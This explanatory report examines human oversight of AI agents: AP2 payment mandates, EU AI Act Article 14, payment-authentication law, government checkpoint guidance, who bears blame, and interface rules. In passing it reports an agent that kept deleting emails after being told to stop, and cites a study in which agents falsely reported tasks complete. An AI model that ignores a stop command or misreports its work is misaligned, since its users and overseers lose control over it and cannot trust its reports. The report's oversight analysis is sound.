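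For the "human present" mode, in which the user has to be there only for the final approval, AP2's *Flow Examples* describes roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the checkout, including what she is buying and the price.
2. The trusted surface shows her the purchase, checks her identity and asks for her consent.
3. It signs two records, called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout.
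4. Her wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the purchase mandate matches the current cart, then takes the payment.

If the agent changes the shirt, the size or the price after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the shop must refuse the order. This is the same kind of binding as Tom's list. In the shirt example, the user wouldn't have signed any mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. The user loses this protection if the agent can instead use an ordinary checkout with a saved card.

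In the "human not present" mode, the user approves limits in advance, such as a blue shirt for less than $30. The mandate containing these limits also includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use the mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that allows the agent to finish. When the agent finds a shirt, it signs for that purchase with its own key, and the shop then checks the purchase against the user's limits.

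The limits protect the user only from mistakes she anticipated. A blue shirt for $28 passes even if the seller has terrible reviews. If a shop isn't sure whether a purchase fits the limits, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error and bring the user back to approve it herself, which is a kind of step-up.

In either mode, the signature might not come from the user, because AP2 also allows an agent provider on a trusted list to sign for her with its own key. The shop then knows only that the provider claims she approved the purchase, and has to trust the provider's sign-in and consent screens.

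AP2 also forbids an agent from using the same advance approval for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the agent is the party AP2 is designed not to trust, so someone else has to keep track of used approvals to enforce the rule. The wallet provider is probably best placed to do this, because a dishonest agent could take the same approval to two different shops.

Even with these records, it can be hard to connect a purchase to the instruction behind it. In Luitel's example, the shop, the agent provider and the payment company each have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the request to find a shirt but not buy it. Luitel proposes a task reference, a random identifier for one job that every company involved would store. The agent provider would bind it to the limits the user approved, and the shop would check those limits before taking the money. Because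 even a random identifier can link someone's activity across services, Luitel recommends making it short-lived and showing it only to the companies involved in the task.

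## Legal duties and responsibility for the person present

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design certain risky systems so that people can oversee them, and European payment law requires banks to authenticate the payer. Neither requires anyone to watch an agent throughout a task. Several governments also advise companies to get a person's approval at set points, but this advice isn't legally binding.

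### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight and covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
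- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The agent OpenClaw kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop, so it would probably have failed the last of these requirements if it had been a high-risk system.

The design requirement concerns what people are able to do, so an agent that screens job applicants could meet it with a clear live view and a working stop button even when nobody is looking at the screen. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the deployer can decide how to organize their work. Because oversight has to match the system's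 risk, autonomy and context, a company might conclude that a particular system needs somebody watching, though the Act doesn't make that a general rule.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. Since classification depends on purpose, most ordinary agents are not high-risk. The first three rows below follow *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and the last applies the same test to the electricity bill.

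| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Reads invoices and triggers payments | Only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Answers customers and processes refunds | Only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Pays a household's electricity bill | No |

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Under this reading, a company couldn't avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to oversee the system. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk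 systems.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the Act's only requirement in this article for a second person. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. (Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint is a different kind of check, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.)

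If a football stadium uses cameras to find people who are banned from matches, two stewards must each compare a man's face with the photograph on file before an agent cancels his ticket. They don't have to watch the agent or be in the same room. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two to come from one organization or several, and one of them can be the person operating the system, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If both stewards compare the same blurred image, they may well make the same mistake.

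The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces are therefore not automatically exempt, but the exception covers some of the situations where a wrong match can do the most harm, such as arrests.

### When the rules start to apply

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses, including biometric identification, from August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

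Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold before the date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Providers of AI agents often replace the underlying model. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, a hiring agent launched in November 2027 could run for years without meeting Article 14.

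### Three kinds of oversight

Article 14 does not specify when the person should carry out oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes real-time oversight from retrospective oversight (reviewing actions afterwards) and continuous oversight (ongoing monitoring of the whole system).

The paper argues that retrospective oversight can be insufficient for irreversible actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, if the provider's risk assessment finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a hiring agent sends 300 rejections overnight, a recruiter who reads the log in the morning can apologise to the people it wrongly rejected, but some may already have accepted other jobs.

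In such a case, the paper calls for real-time measures, such as confirmation prompts, undo functions and adjustable limits on what the agent does alone. A recruiter who approves the rejections before they go out would therefore provide real-time oversight without watching the agent produce them. This is one reading of the Act by researchers, not an official interpretation.

Reviewing afterwards is also weak because the agent's own report may be wrong. The paper cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the systems they were working on showed otherwise. A reviewer who reads only the agent's report would miss this, so the log should come from the system where the action took place.

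The paper's proposal to suspend only the steps that depend on a held action would make real-time oversight less disruptive. If the recruiter holds one applicant's rejection, the agent can keep arranging interviews for another job. Finding every dependency would be difficult, though, because the proposal covers only steps that directly use the held action's output, and steps can affect each other without sharing data. If a company holds a £900 refund while its agent pays other bills, those payments might leave too little money for the refund. The software would need to track shared limits, such as an account balance, as well as the flow of data.

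### How payment law treats the payer

Payment law applies to the electricity bill even though Article 14 does not. The main EU text is the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2), which predates today's agents and doesn't mention them. The UK has kept broadly similar rules since leaving the EU.

Article 97 of the directive requires strong customer authentication when a payer accesses her account online or initiates an electronic payment. She must supply at least two independent proofs from different categories: something only she knows, such as a PIN; something only she has, such as her phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. Under the directive's technical standards, the bank must make her aware of both, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes.

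The agent can therefore fill in the form, but the bank should normally ask the woman herself to authenticate the £143 payment. Like AP2's "human present" mode, the law covers that moment, not the steps before it.

The technical standards contain one rule that resembles a presence requirement. After a payer logs in to her account, the bank can allow no more than five minutes without activity by her. An agent's clicks aren't her activity in the ordinary sense, but a bank that can't distinguish them from hers will keep the session open while she is away.

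Banks can also skip strong authentication for some payments, including those to payees on a trusted list, repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and online payments of up to €30 within certain limits. An agent in a logged-in account might make such a payment with no new check. Adding someone to the trusted list requires authentication, which gives the woman a chance to notice a fraudster's account before the agent can pay it without further authentication.

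If the payment goes wrong, the customer's legal position depends on whether she authorized it. A bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment, and if it didn't require strong authentication, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. But suppose she told the agent to pay £143 and it paid £1,430 to a trusted payee. She consented to a payment but not to that amount, and the directive has no specific rule for a mistake by her own software. If she authenticated the £1,430 herself without reading it, the bank has a much better argument that she authorized it.

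In the United States, Regulation E generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to her account and hadn't yet told the bank that this person no longer had permission. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person, so the bank may not cover an agent's mistakes if a user gives it her password.

### Official advice on checkpoints

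Several governments have published advice specifically about agents. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, recommends requiring human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the ministry MDDI, presents this as guidance for organizations. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Complexity is a doubtful measure of how much involvement a task needs, since one simple command can delete a database.

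Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that Singapore advises companies to supplement human approvals with automated monitoring and, more unusually, to check whether the approvals are effective. Companies could do this by planting errors for reviewers to catch, much as airports test screeners by adding images of false weapons to luggage X-rays.

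Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that on 1 May the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions and strictly limit what agents can access. Like Singapore's framework, the guidance calls for approval but not continuous monitoring.

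Advice from a data protection authority carries more weight because the authority also enforces the GDPR, which is binding. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes guidance that Spain's authority published in February 2026. The guidance adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent shouldn't do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The rule began as an engineering guideline against prompt injection and isn't in the GDPR.

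The mail-order company's agent could well do all three, since it reads messages from strangers, opens customers' records and deletes them. Under the Spanish guidance, the company would have to add human oversight or remove one of the three, for example by letting the agent only mark records for deletion. The authority also says that an organization remains legally responsible for an agent it deploys, even when the agent acts autonomously. The Dutch authority took the same position that month.

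### Who gets the blame

The main objection to requiring a person to be present is that they may take the blame for the agent's failures. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis of Article 14 by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. Fink also sees an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and other safeguards. A company that has a person supervising its agent may see less need to limit what the agent can delete.

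The AI Act places its duties on companies rather than on the person overseeing the system, but that person's conduct still becomes evidence. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the person followed the system's instructions will matter if the system causes harm and someone questions whether the company complied. If the instructions say to check every record carefully, any missed error looks like that person's failure.

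The fatal Uber crash in Arizona shows that responsibility can be divided unevenly between a company and the person it employs to supervise a system. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had been looking at her phone and had some power to prevent the failure, but the company had given her a job in which attention predictably fades.

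A user at home could have a similar problem. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers strictly liable for damage caused by defective software, including the loss of personal data such as family photos. But it lets courts reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. If a provider had told the user to watch the agent and she left the room, the provider could argue that she was partly at fault for the loss. A presence rule might then protect the provider even if watching would have made no difference.

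Defenders of named responsibility reply that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. If nobody in particular is responsible, each employee can assume that a colleague has checked. A 2000 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives this view some support. Participants worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on it too much.

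Extra care helps only with mistakes that a careful person can catch. If Tom's screen shows an unpaid refund, knowing that he will have to explain himself may make him read more closely. But if the agent has matched the request to the wrong customer and his screen doesn't show the request, he can still approve the deletion however carefully he reads. Blaming him for that would mostly teach him to press Stop whenever he feels unsure, or to avoid the job.

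The duty is fair only if the company gives Tom what he needs to carry it out. He needs the authority to stop a deletion without asking his manager, and the company mustn't punish him for a reasonable false alarm. He needs enough time for each record and a limit on how many he checks in a shift. If the company cut the hold from 30 seconds to three so that he could get through 400 records, it should take responsibility for what he then missed. He also needs the relevant information, including the customer's original message as well as the agent's summary.

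When something goes wrong, the company could ask whether another trained, attentive person in the same position would probably have stopped it. It can test this by showing several colleagues the same record, mixed in with records that have no problems. If nine out of ten miss the problem, the fault lies with the screen or the procedure.

In such a dispute, the company could use the sample policy's log against Tom because it records how long ago he last touched the screen. The log does not record what the screen showed, which might clear him. Adding the names of the displayed fields would help, without keeping the customer's data.

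### Regulating the interface

Laws could go further and require specific on-screen controls. Feng and colleagues propose requiring six design patterns: watch mode, visible plans and actions, ways to interrupt or take over, user-defined rules, editable memory, and clear information about the isolated environment in which an agent runs.

They argue that such rules are familiar and affect more than the interface. Several countries already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, and the button is useful only if the sender's system removes the address. Similarly, a developer who has to provide a working pause button must build an agent that can pause. They also want to prevent developers from removing safeguards for convenience or under market pressure. OpenAI withdrew watch mode after the paper appeared, which shows that a company can drop such a feature, although its reasons aren't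 known.

The study's sample supports the general proposal better than it supports watch mode. The researchers chose 22 publicly available, interactive systems that work in several steps and use tools or take actions, including both commercial products and research prototypes. They studied papers and demonstrations, and tested the systems where they could. This is a reasonable way to find out which designs exist, but it can't show which ones prevent harm.

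They describe only three examples of watch mode. Two of them, OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, have since been withdrawn. The third, a research system called Gumbo, filters sensitive information out of what it learns from a user's screen, which doesn't require anyone to watch. Their definition of watch mode combines supervision with limits on what the agent sees, so a regulator would first have to decide which of the two to mandate.

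Feng and colleagues recommend regulating first where developers have the least incentive to act. Watch mode is a strong candidate by that test, because it makes a product less convenient. But they warn that rules can backfire, citing the consent pop-ups that followed the GDPR, and they want regulators to test the effects on users. People could easily end up dismissing a mandatory "Please keep watching" message the way they dismiss those pop-ups.

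They suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators check whether a required design exists and works as expected. For watch mode, an evaluator could open a bank's site, leave the page, and time how long the agent takes to stop. The result would apply only to that bank, that way of leaving and that version of the product. An outsider may not be able to tell why an agent failed to pause, as Willison's trial showed, so a law would probably have to require providers to tell evaluators which sites trigger the rule and what counts as leaving.

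Showing that the rule protects people is much more expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For example, an evaluator would need nearly 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that watch mode raises the share of users who stop a planted error from 40% to 60%. The evaluator might also have to repeat the experiment when the product changes. A checklist would cost far less, but a product could pass it by pausing reliably whenever the user leaves, even if the users who stay catch no errors.
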